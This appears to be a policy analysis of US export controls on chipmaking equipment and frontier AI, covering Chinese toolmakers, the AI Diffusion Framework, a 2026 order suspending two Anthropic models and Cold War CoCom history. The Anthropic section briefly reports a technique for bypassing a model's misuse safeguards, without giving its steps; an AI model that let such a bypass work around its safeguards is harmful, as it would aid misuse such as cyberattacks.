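Allen traces China's official aim of replacing foreign equipment to a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A September 2015 technical roadmap added targets for toolmakers: half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020, 30% for 20- to 14-nanometre chips by 2025, and a Chinese EUV machine by 2030. State funding also came early, with Naura, one of the two leading Chinese toolmakers, receiving $1.3 billion in 2021 alone.

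Allen also collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It grew very rapidly after 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021, which makes it hard to argue that the 2022 controls started the boom. He suggests that earlier American restrictions made Chinese companies more interested in buying domestic machines while Chinese toolmakers could still buy American parts and hire American experts. The October 2022 rules then cut off much of that help. He calls this explanation only plausible. His data leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries and SMEE, which don't publish these figures and may have done much of the recent spending.

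China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, without American export controls as a cause. Allen uses this example to show that Chinese companies can replace foreign suppliers for other reasons.

But for years Chinese fabs largely ignored the official goal and bought American machines because those were better, as Whitney and colleagues point out. This began to change after Washington cut off ZTE in 2018, and the shift sped up greatly after October 2022. Companies told Whitney and colleagues that officials had given fabs lists of approved Chinese suppliers, and that fabs were buying from them even when the machines produced more faulty chips. Between January and August 2023, Chinese suppliers won 47% of equipment tenders from Chinese contract chipmakers. Industry insiders in China also say that foreign restrictions sped up the growth of domestic toolmaking, according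 to Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*.

The Chinese government wanted to build up its own toolmakers and had the money to do it before 2018, but the toolmakers lacked willing customers, and the American controls helped to provide them. That is a drawback of the controls, though a smaller one than the total growth of Chinese toolmakers suggests. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not improve. The secretary-general of China's equipment industry association told Yicai that dozens of companies were making much the same machines.

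### Design software

American companies came closest to a monopoly in design software, so a loss of customers there would matter most. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (the American subsidiary of a German group) had about 90% of the Chinese market in 2021 and about 80% in 2023. The figures come from a Shanghai consultancy and are cited in the design-software paper in the same CSIS series as the work of Whitney and colleagues. Elsewhere, that paper puts the share at nearly 70% without explaining the difference.

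China's market for chip design software was worth $1.69 billion in 2023, so ten percentage points amount to about $170 million a year. Chinese companies have mostly replaced programs for single steps of a design process that has more than forty. Experts cited in the CSIS paper doubt that China can produce leading design software within the next decade. Empyrean, the best-known Chinese supplier, compared replacing Synopsys and Cadence to asking carmakers "to build rockets". The paper, part of a series written to warn about designing out, concludes that staff shortages and weak enforcement are bigger threats to the American position in chip design.

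Chinese customers have since had a stronger reason to look for alternatives. In late May 2025 Washington abruptly restricted sales of design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in early July. This showed customers that they could lose access to American software. The market figures for 2023 predate the restrictions, so they do not reflect their effect.

### Have allied toolmakers removed American parts?

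The claim that allied toolmakers are removing American parts rests largely on one unnamed source. This person told Whitney and colleagues that a Japanese toolmaker was taking American components out of its supply chain and advertising its machines as outside US authority, and suggested that many others were doing the same. Other people in the industry described foreign suppliers who advertised their non-American inputs to Chinese buyers. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little public data to estimate how common this is. They add that companies avoid the subject for fear of worrying investors. That may well be true, but such silence would make the claim about American parts almost impossible to check.

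Allen quotes a Japanese executive who said his company would develop duplicate supply chains, one for an American-led bloc and one for a Chinese-led bloc. The executive was describing a plan and did not name the parts involved. Allen's industry sources said that Chinese customers were asking both American and foreign toolmakers to keep US citizens away from their orders and to ship from outside the United States, which a company can do without changing the machine.

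There appears to be no public evidence of a Dutch or South Korean toolmaker removing American parts to escape the controls. To do so, ASML would have to replace the light sources that its subsidiary makes in San Diego.

Patel and colleagues consider it "effectively impossible", even in the medium term, to remove everything American from a chipmaking machine. They say a toolmaker that dropped Windows, for example, would have to rewrite much of its software and might not find a good enough replacement. They also say that Tokyo Electron uses American designs, software or components in every machine it ships. Their argument concerns the strictest rule, under which any American content counts. Staying under the old 25% threshold is far easier, and the Japanese company in the anecdote may have needed to do only that. Washington introduced the chip rule two weeks after Whitney and colleagues published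 their paper in November 2024. The rule has exempted Japanese companies that ship from Japan, so they still have a reason to stay below 25% but little reason to go further.

Fear of the US government can also make allied companies more cautious. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, a Japanese equipment executive said "we could be in deep trouble if we take advantage" of the ban, according to the Oman Observer's *Top Japanese chip firms honour US blacklist of Chinese companies*.

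Some allied chipmakers are designing out Chinese equipment. TSMC has excluded it from its production lines for two-nanometre chips, according to a Nikkei report that TrendForce summarises. Samsung and SK Hynix have been installing fewer machines from Mattson, a Chinese-owned toolmaker based in California. Price and performance may explain part of the decline, but industry observers also mentioned the risk of American regulation. A Chinese machine is a bigger risk to these companies than an American one because they sell to American customers and are building or planning plants in the United States.

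A Chinese fab that buys from Tokyo Electron instead of Lam Research is also avoiding an American supplier, but the Japanese machine may contain many American parts. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Congress that foreign competitors' sales in China had jumped after the American controls, though his testimony, *Export Control Loopholes* (Ball, 2025), gives no figures. Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment and related tools to China rose by 82% in the year to the first quarter of 2024, according to Whitney and colleagues. But Chinese fabs were stockpiling from all suppliers at the time, and two years later Japanese sales were falling.

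### American toolmakers build abroad

American toolmakers responded to the controls mainly by shipping from other countries. Allen compared the sales of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA in China, excluding services, with US exports of chipmaking machines to China. The companies' sales were 1.1 times US exports in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024.

Patel and colleagues give the example of an etching chamber needed to make the newest transistors. Lam could not export it to China from its American factories, but it could legally ship the same chamber from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab, as long as no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

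The December 2024 rules closed this route for the most advanced machines, but companies kept using it for others. In 2025 Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia and Singapore overtook those from the United States, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third to about $2 billion, while the three companies earned nearly $19 billion in China. The machines are still American designs under American control, but the United States has lost factory work, some of which would have moved anyway to serve Asian customers and collect subsidies.

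Final assembly abroad does not free an American machine from US export controls. Applied Materials made ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts, in Massachusetts and sent them to its South Korean subsidiary for finishing. From there they went to SMIC, which had been on the Entity List since December 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated the machines as still subject to its rules. In February 2026 it announced that Applied Materials would pay about $252 million for shipping them without licences, roughly twice their value and the most the law allows. The company earns billions of dollars a year in China, so it can afford the fine, but the case is still a warning to other toolmakers.

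### What happened to American suppliers after a customer was blacklisted

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper revised in 2025, is the most careful measurement of the cost to American companies. It covers all 732 Chinese organisations that the Bureau had put on the Entity List or two related lists, and uses a commercial database of business relationships to identify the American companies that had been selling to them.

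For each round of listings, the study compared American suppliers that had just lost a customer with suppliers of similar size in the same industry that sold to China but not to anyone on the lists. It followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after. If the groups had been moving in parallel before the listing and then diverged, the gap is the estimated effect of the controls, a method called difference-in-differences.

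| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Ending relationships with Chinese customers not on the lists | Up 50% to 75% |
| Starting relationships with new Chinese customers | Down 60% to 68% |
| Share price, in the 20 days after a listing | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Within three years the suppliers had fewer customers overall, and they had not replaced the Chinese customers they lost with new ones in the United States or friendly countries. The share-price effect works out at a loss of $857 million for the average supplier, which Crosignani and colleagues multiply by 156 suppliers to get a total loss of about $130 billion.

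The first two rows of the table are the most surprising, because they show American companies dropping Chinese customers to whom they could still legally sell. Crosignani and colleagues suspect the companies feared that these customers would pass goods on to blacklisted firms or be blacklisted next. In such cases the American supplier ends the relationship, and the Chinese customer has to find a replacement.

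Chinese companies on the lists found replacements by forming new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing non-US suppliers also gained revenue, especially those based in US-allied countries, but there was no clear evidence of a significant gain in profits.

The study is good evidence that American controls shift business towards Chinese and allied suppliers, but more limited evidence about toolmaking today. It covers American exporters in many industries, with electronics and industrial machinery the largest. The company accounts end in 2022, so the results mostly reflect the blacklisting of companies such as Huawei and capture little of the effect of the October 2022 rules. The database also counts customers without recording how much each one buys, and a toolmaker with a few huge customers can make up for losing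 one by selling more to the others.

### Are American toolmakers losing or prospering?

Lam lost its largest Chinese customer, a memory maker, in 2023 because of the controls, and other buyers made up for the lost sales within a year. Patel and colleagues collected examples like this from earnings calls to argue that the controls had done American toolmakers little harm. Applied Materials told investors that trade rules kept it out of more than 10% of the Chinese market, and that it had grown faster than the world market for the fifth year in a row. Its finance chief said that machines it could not ship to China would go to customers elsewhere.

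Allen reached a similar conclusion from the three American companies' accounts. Their revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. He thinks this was mainly because Chinese fabs were buying ahead of the next set of controls. He also argues that demand for machines follows demand for chips, so if a Chinese fab cannot make an advanced chip, a fab in Taiwan or South Korea will buy the machine and make the chip instead.

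Whitney and colleagues saw a problem in the same growth. They wrote that American sales were rising because the Chinese market was booming, but would have risen faster without the controls, and that American companies were losing market share. Less revenue from China, they argued, would eventually mean less research. The two CSIS papers disagree less about the facts than about what to compare American sales with.

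All three groups have a point of view. American toolmakers helped fund the research by Whitney and colleagues, and the RAND Corporation funded Allen's. SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry and wants tighter controls. Events since late 2024 are a better test of each argument.

The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA each reported record revenue in their 2025 financial years, about $59 billion in total, and each earned more than 30% of its revenue in China. Allen's stockpiling explanation has also held up fairly well. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales peaked at about half in 2024. By the first quarter of 2025 it had fallen to 34%, compared with 31% at Lam, 27% at ASML, 26% at KLA and 25% at Applied Materials, according to TrendForce (2025). A year later, Tokyo Electron's share was 27%. But total Chinese spending stayed level, so Chinese toolmakers took part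 of the sales that Japanese toolmakers lost.

That supports Whitney and colleagues' claim that Chinese suppliers are rising, but not their claim that allied toolmakers will benefit in the long run. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues predicted this outcome for etching. They wrote that if Washington barred Lam and Applied Materials from selling simpler etching machines to China, the business would go to the Chinese toolmaker AMEC rather than Tokyo Electron, because the Chinese government was determined to have AMEC get it.

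They also argue that selling machines to China speeds up their replacement by Chinese ones. Chinese fabs often set a domestic machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both until the domestic one matches. If so, a lenient policy would have prolonged American toolmakers' sales of simpler machines while helping their competitors learn, but it would not have saved their position in that market.

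American toolmakers' record revenue in China is now more exposed than it looks, because state-owned fabs are the least likely to resist an official quota. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that most of what the leading American and allied toolmakers earned in China in 2024 came from state-owned companies, and that each toolmaker had more than doubled its dependence on them since 2022.

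### Why market share cannot settle the cause

The American share of Chinese fabs' machine purchases can fall because of the export bans themselves as well as because of designing out. Suppose Chinese fabs buy 100 machines a year, 40 of them American, and Washington then bans the sale of ten of those 40. If the fabs buy ten from Japan instead, the American share falls from 40% to 30%. If nobody will sell them replacements, they buy 90 machines and the American share is 33%. In both cases the share falls even though no fab has avoided an American machine it could have bought. If the fabs also switch five more orders from American to Chinese suppliers because they fear the next ban, those five are designing out in response to the controls, but the published share combines them with the ten.

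The statistics don't show whether fabs switch to Chinese machines because of sanctions, lower prices or an official's instructions. ETNews reported that in 2026 a worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment, along with the sanctions, was sending Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers.

Timing also makes design-out harder to measure. When Chinese fabs stockpile foreign machines before a ban, the foreign share rises, then drops when they stop, even if their supplier preferences have not changed. Japanese sales show a sharp fall if measured from 2024 but growth if measured from 2019.

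A better test compares types of machine that Washington controls with types that it doesn't. Bernstein's analysts found that Chinese progress depended on how difficult the technology was, and Allen concludes that controls do not predict that progress. But Washington chose to control the machines that are hardest to make, which weakens the comparison, because slow progress on those machines could hide a push to replace them.

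In MIR's data, Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for packaging and testing equipment, which American rules restrict much less, rose from 19% in 2021 to 36% in 2025. But Tavenner found that their share of the world market fell in 2025. Both can be true if buyers outside China, who rarely choose Chinese machines, increased their spending faster than buyers in China did.

The most useful evidence would be the results of tenders for older machines that American companies are free to sell. If American companies lose these tenders to suppliers offering worse machines at similar prices, the buyers are avoiding them for some reason other than the ban itself. Several American toolmakers told Whitney and colleagues that they had lost Chinese customers this way, and the researchers proposed that the Commerce Department survey the industry, including its sales of older machines. The companies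 have been wary of such surveys because they would have to hand over confidential sales data.

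## What happened when the United States restricted frontier AI?

A toolmaker may need years to replace an American part, but a company that uses an AI model over the internet can often change suppliers within weeks. If American pressure drives customers away anywhere, it should do so first among companies that use AI models. There have been three cases since January 2025. Washington tried to ration AI chips worldwide and to control model weights, a model's trained parameters. It barred foreigners from two models made by the American company Anthropic. Then it restricted Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres.

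### The AI Diffusion Framework

A week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which divided countries into three groups to determine where the world's AI chips could go.

| Group | Advanced AI chips, 2025 to 2027 | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom | No national limit | No licence for companies headquartered there |
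| Most other countries | About 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country, or the equivalent | Licence needed |
| China, Russia, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, normally refused |

BIS set the national limit at 790 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 15,824. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and companies could apply to build larger data centres abroad if they met strict security standards.

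According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control on weights covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, except open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The framework also applied to weights produced abroad, so a model trained in Poland on Nvidia chips could have needed an American licence.

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group, including Poland, Portugal and Greece. The European Commission expressed concern and argued that selling AI chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The grouping was also hard to reconcile with the EU's single market, in which goods that enter Germany can move freely to Poland. Poland, a NATO member, protested too. American chipmakers objected that the Biden administration had consulted them too little. The Semiconductor Industry Association's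 *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) called the framework "poorly calibrated" and rejected the government's claim that it would leave most AI technology alone.

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. One reason it gave was that assigning dozens of countries second-tier status would have harmed relations with them.

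Critics had predicted that the limits would push buyers towards Chinese chips, but the limits never took effect, so nobody can tell from this episode whether the critics were right. Buyers could not have switched quickly in any case. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and Chinese customers wanted most of them. On the day it withdrew the framework, BIS had also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break American law.

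### Why Anthropic switched its models off for everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations could use it, to defend computer systems under Project Glasswing.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. A senior administration official quoted by Lawrence (2026),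 in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's response to the vulnerability.

Anthropic could not block only foreigners. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. One business account may serve employees from a dozen countries, and many requests come automatically from sales systems and programming tools. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that a foreign employee who used such a tool could count as having access. So Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

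### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered foreigners of every nationality. Kessler later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

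The letter's legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one provision the letter cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the Commerce Department also applied it to Britons and Canadians. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

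American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. But Fable 5 users send questions and get answers without seeing the weights or the code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone does not amount to the release of a technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

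The government's best reply is that a rival can use distillation, sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to the Harvard essay, programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, slowly and imperfectly, yet giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is weaker if distillation is cheap and works well. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, so a court has much less reason to rule on it.

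### The British request

The British government asked Washington for an exemption, and DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that Washington refused. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a Telegraph source who put the chances at zero, and reports that officials expected any relief to apply worldwide. It also reports that the administration wanted to force Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while it assessed them, and was not targeting Britain or Europe. An exemption for Britain would have worked against that purpose.

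The Dutch had regained licensing authority over ASML's machines by adding them to their export control list. Britain had no such control of its own to offer, because Anthropic, an American company, controlled the models.

Washington eased the order in two steps. On 26 June it let named organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and had promised the government expanded early access to future models.

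Anthropic also tested what the bypass had made possible and found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is right, the order kept allies from using an American model for something a Chinese one could also do.

The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Anthropic was not the only company affected, as the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

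### Renting American chips in other countries

China's AI companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent them, for example by paying a data centre in Malaysia and running their work there over the internet. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies need a licence to receive the chips anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A Malaysian-owned data centre could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

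Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points, or about 760 H100s. A Malaysian data centre could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without triggering the rule, but not 800. If two linked data centres each rented the company 400, BIS would add them together. The rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for local customers and later took on Chinese customers.

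Operators that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". In practice, operators have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press).

Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American. A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a licensing decision before it can expand, while an American competitor in Malaysia can expand without a licence as long as the supplier reports the sale.

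BIS did not write the rule. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council did. Host governments reacted cautiously:

- Singapore's ministries said they were studying the details, and the government added that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, as Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.
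- Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

Malaysia had good reason to avoid a quarrel because it had attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, most of it worth little without American chips. But some projects also depend on Chinese demand, and investors and lenders were reassessing them within days, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). In early December the rule was less than three weeks old, and it was too early to tell whether operators would drop Chinese customers or look for other chips.

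### What allies said and what they did

The June order produced much stronger reactions than the November rule. On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that France could not "rely on the goodwill of certain partners". He announced that the civil service would use a tool based on models from Mistral, a French company, and that the domestic intelligence agency would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product.

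These announcements come closest to actual switching, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Governments rarely choose a tool for the whole civil service in four days, so the decision to use Mistral was probably well under way before the order. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, was still in force, as Bergen and Nussbaum reported in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. The agency may have chosen a replacement for when that contract ends.

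Other statements did not commit anyone to buying anything. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries should "build out and diversify", and British ministers called for more domestic AI. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported a "huge" amount of interest after the order, meaning enquiries rather than contracts. Mistral was in talks to nearly double its valuation, but they had begun before the order.

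Some governments criticised the order while trying to regain access to American models. On 17 June President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". The same day he led talks with other G7 leaders and technology executives on how trusted partners could use the most advanced American models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

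In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman said the EU looked forward to more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos 5, and that in the meantime it was using a cybersecurity model from OpenAI, another American company.

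Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* compares the order with Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American surveillance, which also made allies feel like adversaries. Those disclosures led to years of European calls for independence from American cloud companies, yet European providers' share of their home market roughly halved between 2017 and 2022.

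None of these reactions involved a cancelled contract with an American AI company. Switching would show up in procurement rules that exclude models a foreign government can cut off, in budgets for domestic models, or in the share of work that customers send to non-American models. That share was already rising before June. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reported in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models had grown from about 1% of its traffic in late 2024 to an average of about 13% over the following year. Its customers are mostly software developers, who care a lot about price, so governments may behave differently. Any increase since June has to be compared with that earlier trend before anyone can attribute it to the order.

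As with chipmaking inputs, a backup supplier may be enough protection. Suppose a bank loses $50,000 each day it has to use the next-best model instead of Fable 5. An 18-day interruption would cost it $900,000. If the bank expects that once in ten years, it should be willing to pay up to $90,000 a year to avoid the risk, which could cover keeping a second model tested and ready. Using the weaker model every day would cost over $18 million a year. On these figures, the order should lead companies to add suppliers, but lead few to drop American models entirely.

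### How a model differs from a lithography machine

Chinese fabs could stockpile ASML's machines, but nobody can stockpile access to a model that runs on its developer's servers. Fable 5 became unavailable on the evening the order arrived and returned a day after the order ended. Cutting off a model therefore applies pressure faster than cutting off machines, but it also alarms every customer at once, including allies that Washington did not mean to target.

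AI models are much easier to replace than EUV machines. No company outside the Netherlands sells an EUV machine, but customers who lost Fable 5 could switch the same day to older Anthropic models, OpenAI or an open-weight model. They might have to rewrite instructions and repeat safety checks, but they would not have to redesign a product. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best American ones, so a customer who loses access to the American model loses only that lead, which distillation may shorten.

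A few months without access can still matter a great deal. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. A bank without it would have to defend its systems with weaker tools until a rival model caught up, which helps explain why European officials kept asking for access.

The June order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them onto their own computers, and neither the developer nor a government can take them back. US controls on encryption programs in the 1990s likewise did not remove the copies already abroad. An ally that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is safe from a sudden cut-off, but the strongest such model is probably Chinese, and the ally cannot count on getting the next version.

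A French ministry that moves from Claude to Mistral still depends on an American company for its hardware, because Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips. Clemens Fuest, the president of Germany's ifo Institute, estimated in June that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, against 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Like lithography machines, chips take years to replace, because a rival needs both a competitive design and a factory that can make it. Washington therefore has more leverage over its allies through chips than through models.

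## What held earlier control coalitions together?

The United States has led two other large export control coalitions. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted Western sales of technology to the Soviet bloc for more than four decades. The second formed within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Washington had leverage over its allies in both cases, but it also had leverage in disputes that it lost.

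### How CoCom worked

The United States, Britain and France planned CoCom in private. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and eventually grew to 17, including Japan. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the founders ever wrote their agreement down. They made a gentlemen's agreement to follow whatever licensing rules they all accepted. West German officials thought a formal treaty would destroy CoCom, because parliaments would have to debate the embargo and France would not acknowledge its membership in public.

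CoCom members agreed on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. A French company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Poland applied to its own government, which took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could block the sale. But CoCom's decisions were not legally binding, and a government could approve a blocked sale by declaring a national interest exception. A State Department official counted only about a dozen of these exceptions in 30 years. Each government also enforced the rules itself, so a company that broke them risked prosecution only in its own country.

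Members rarely used the veto. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. American companies had made 419 of the 1,087 requests.

### The Battle Act and the shrinking list

In 1951 Congress tried to use American aid to enforce export controls. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act after its sponsor, required officials to list arms, nuclear materials, petroleum and other strategic goods. If a country knowingly let a listed item go to the Soviet bloc, the United States had to end military, economic and financial aid to that country. Except in cases involving arms or nuclear materials, the president could waive the cutoff if it would clearly harm American security. The House approved the bill unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

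Washington never cut off aid under the act. The president could use a CoCom exception as grounds for a waiver, so American officials sometimes agreed to exceptions to avoid punishing an ally. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat of a cutoff had worked or Washington had avoided confrontations.

CoCom's embargo list offers partial evidence of what held the coalition together. The list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. In 1954, after the fighting had stopped, members cut it from 265 items to 170, and by July 1958 it was down to 118. These figures are researchers' estimates, because CoCom kept its lists secret.

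American aid to Western Europe was still worth $2.9 billion in 1954, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe was worth $2 billion. So the allies got their biggest cut in export controls while they still had more to lose in aid than in trade. By then more than three-quarters of the aid was military. Washington gave it to defend Europe against the Soviet Union, so a threat to withdraw it was hard to believe.

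The United States had less success when it asked allies to restrict goods beyond the agreed lists. In November 1962 it tried to stop allied sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel signed contracts, but Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan could also keep selling. The Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production and finished the pipeline about a year late. Many Europeans suspected that Washington wanted to protect American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil.

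### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's most serious known breach began in 1979, when a Soviet trade organisation sought machines to cut ship propellers. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to supply four for about $17 million. The Soviet buyers wanted the controllers to come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker.

The controllers could move a machine along nine axes at once, which let it cut smooth, complex curves. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter. CoCom allowed sales of controllers for only two axes. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg got export approval by telling their governments that the equipment was simpler and for civilian use. Workers installed the machines at a Leningrad shipyard from 1983, and Toshiba Machine also supplied four five-axis machines.

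The sale probably came to light because Hitori Kumagai, who had worked on it for a Japanese trading company, wrote to CoCom in December 1985 after losing his job. Norwegian police later found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union since 1974. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study from Norway's defence research institute, suggests three reasons for the most serious of these sales. Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy, many European engineers and businessmen regarded the CoCom rules as protection for American industry, and the company specialised in advanced control systems that the rules kept it from selling to the Soviet bloc.

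The case became a scandal in Washington in spring 1987. Members of Congress wanted to ban the companies' products or make Japan and Norway pay for new submarine detection equipment, and the House passed one such proposal by 415 votes to 1. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. A Norwegian defence researcher said the Americans had exaggerated the effect.

Wicken argues that the Pentagon's export control office publicised the case because Congress was about to loosen the controls. Bown (2023) found that the backlash nearly derailed that reform. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. In a September 1987 statement, now in the Reagan Library, it blamed weak national control systems and said allied governments had to fix them.

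Both governments did so before Congress had passed any sanctions. Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, promised President Reagan a new law, and Norway adopted *The Export Control Act* (1987) on 18 December. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The Nomos Corporation, a consultancy whose study the National Academies published, lists what else Japan changed:

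- The trade ministry gained the power to restrict exports for reasons of international peace and security.
- The maximum prison sentence rose from three years to five, and attempted violations became an offence.
- The ministry's export control staff grew from 40 to 103.
- Nearly 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programmes.

The new legal power to restrict exports for security reasons mattered most in the long run. In 1969, after the trade ministry stopped 19 items from going to an exhibition in China, a Tokyo court ruled that the ministry could restrict exports only for economic reasons. The ministry kept enforcing CoCom's lists anyway, and exporters rarely objected. Parliament later put the security power into Articles 25 and 48 of the trade law, which Japan used in 2023 to control chipmaking equipment. But The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1988 that the trade ministry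 still decided which cases to show to other ministries.

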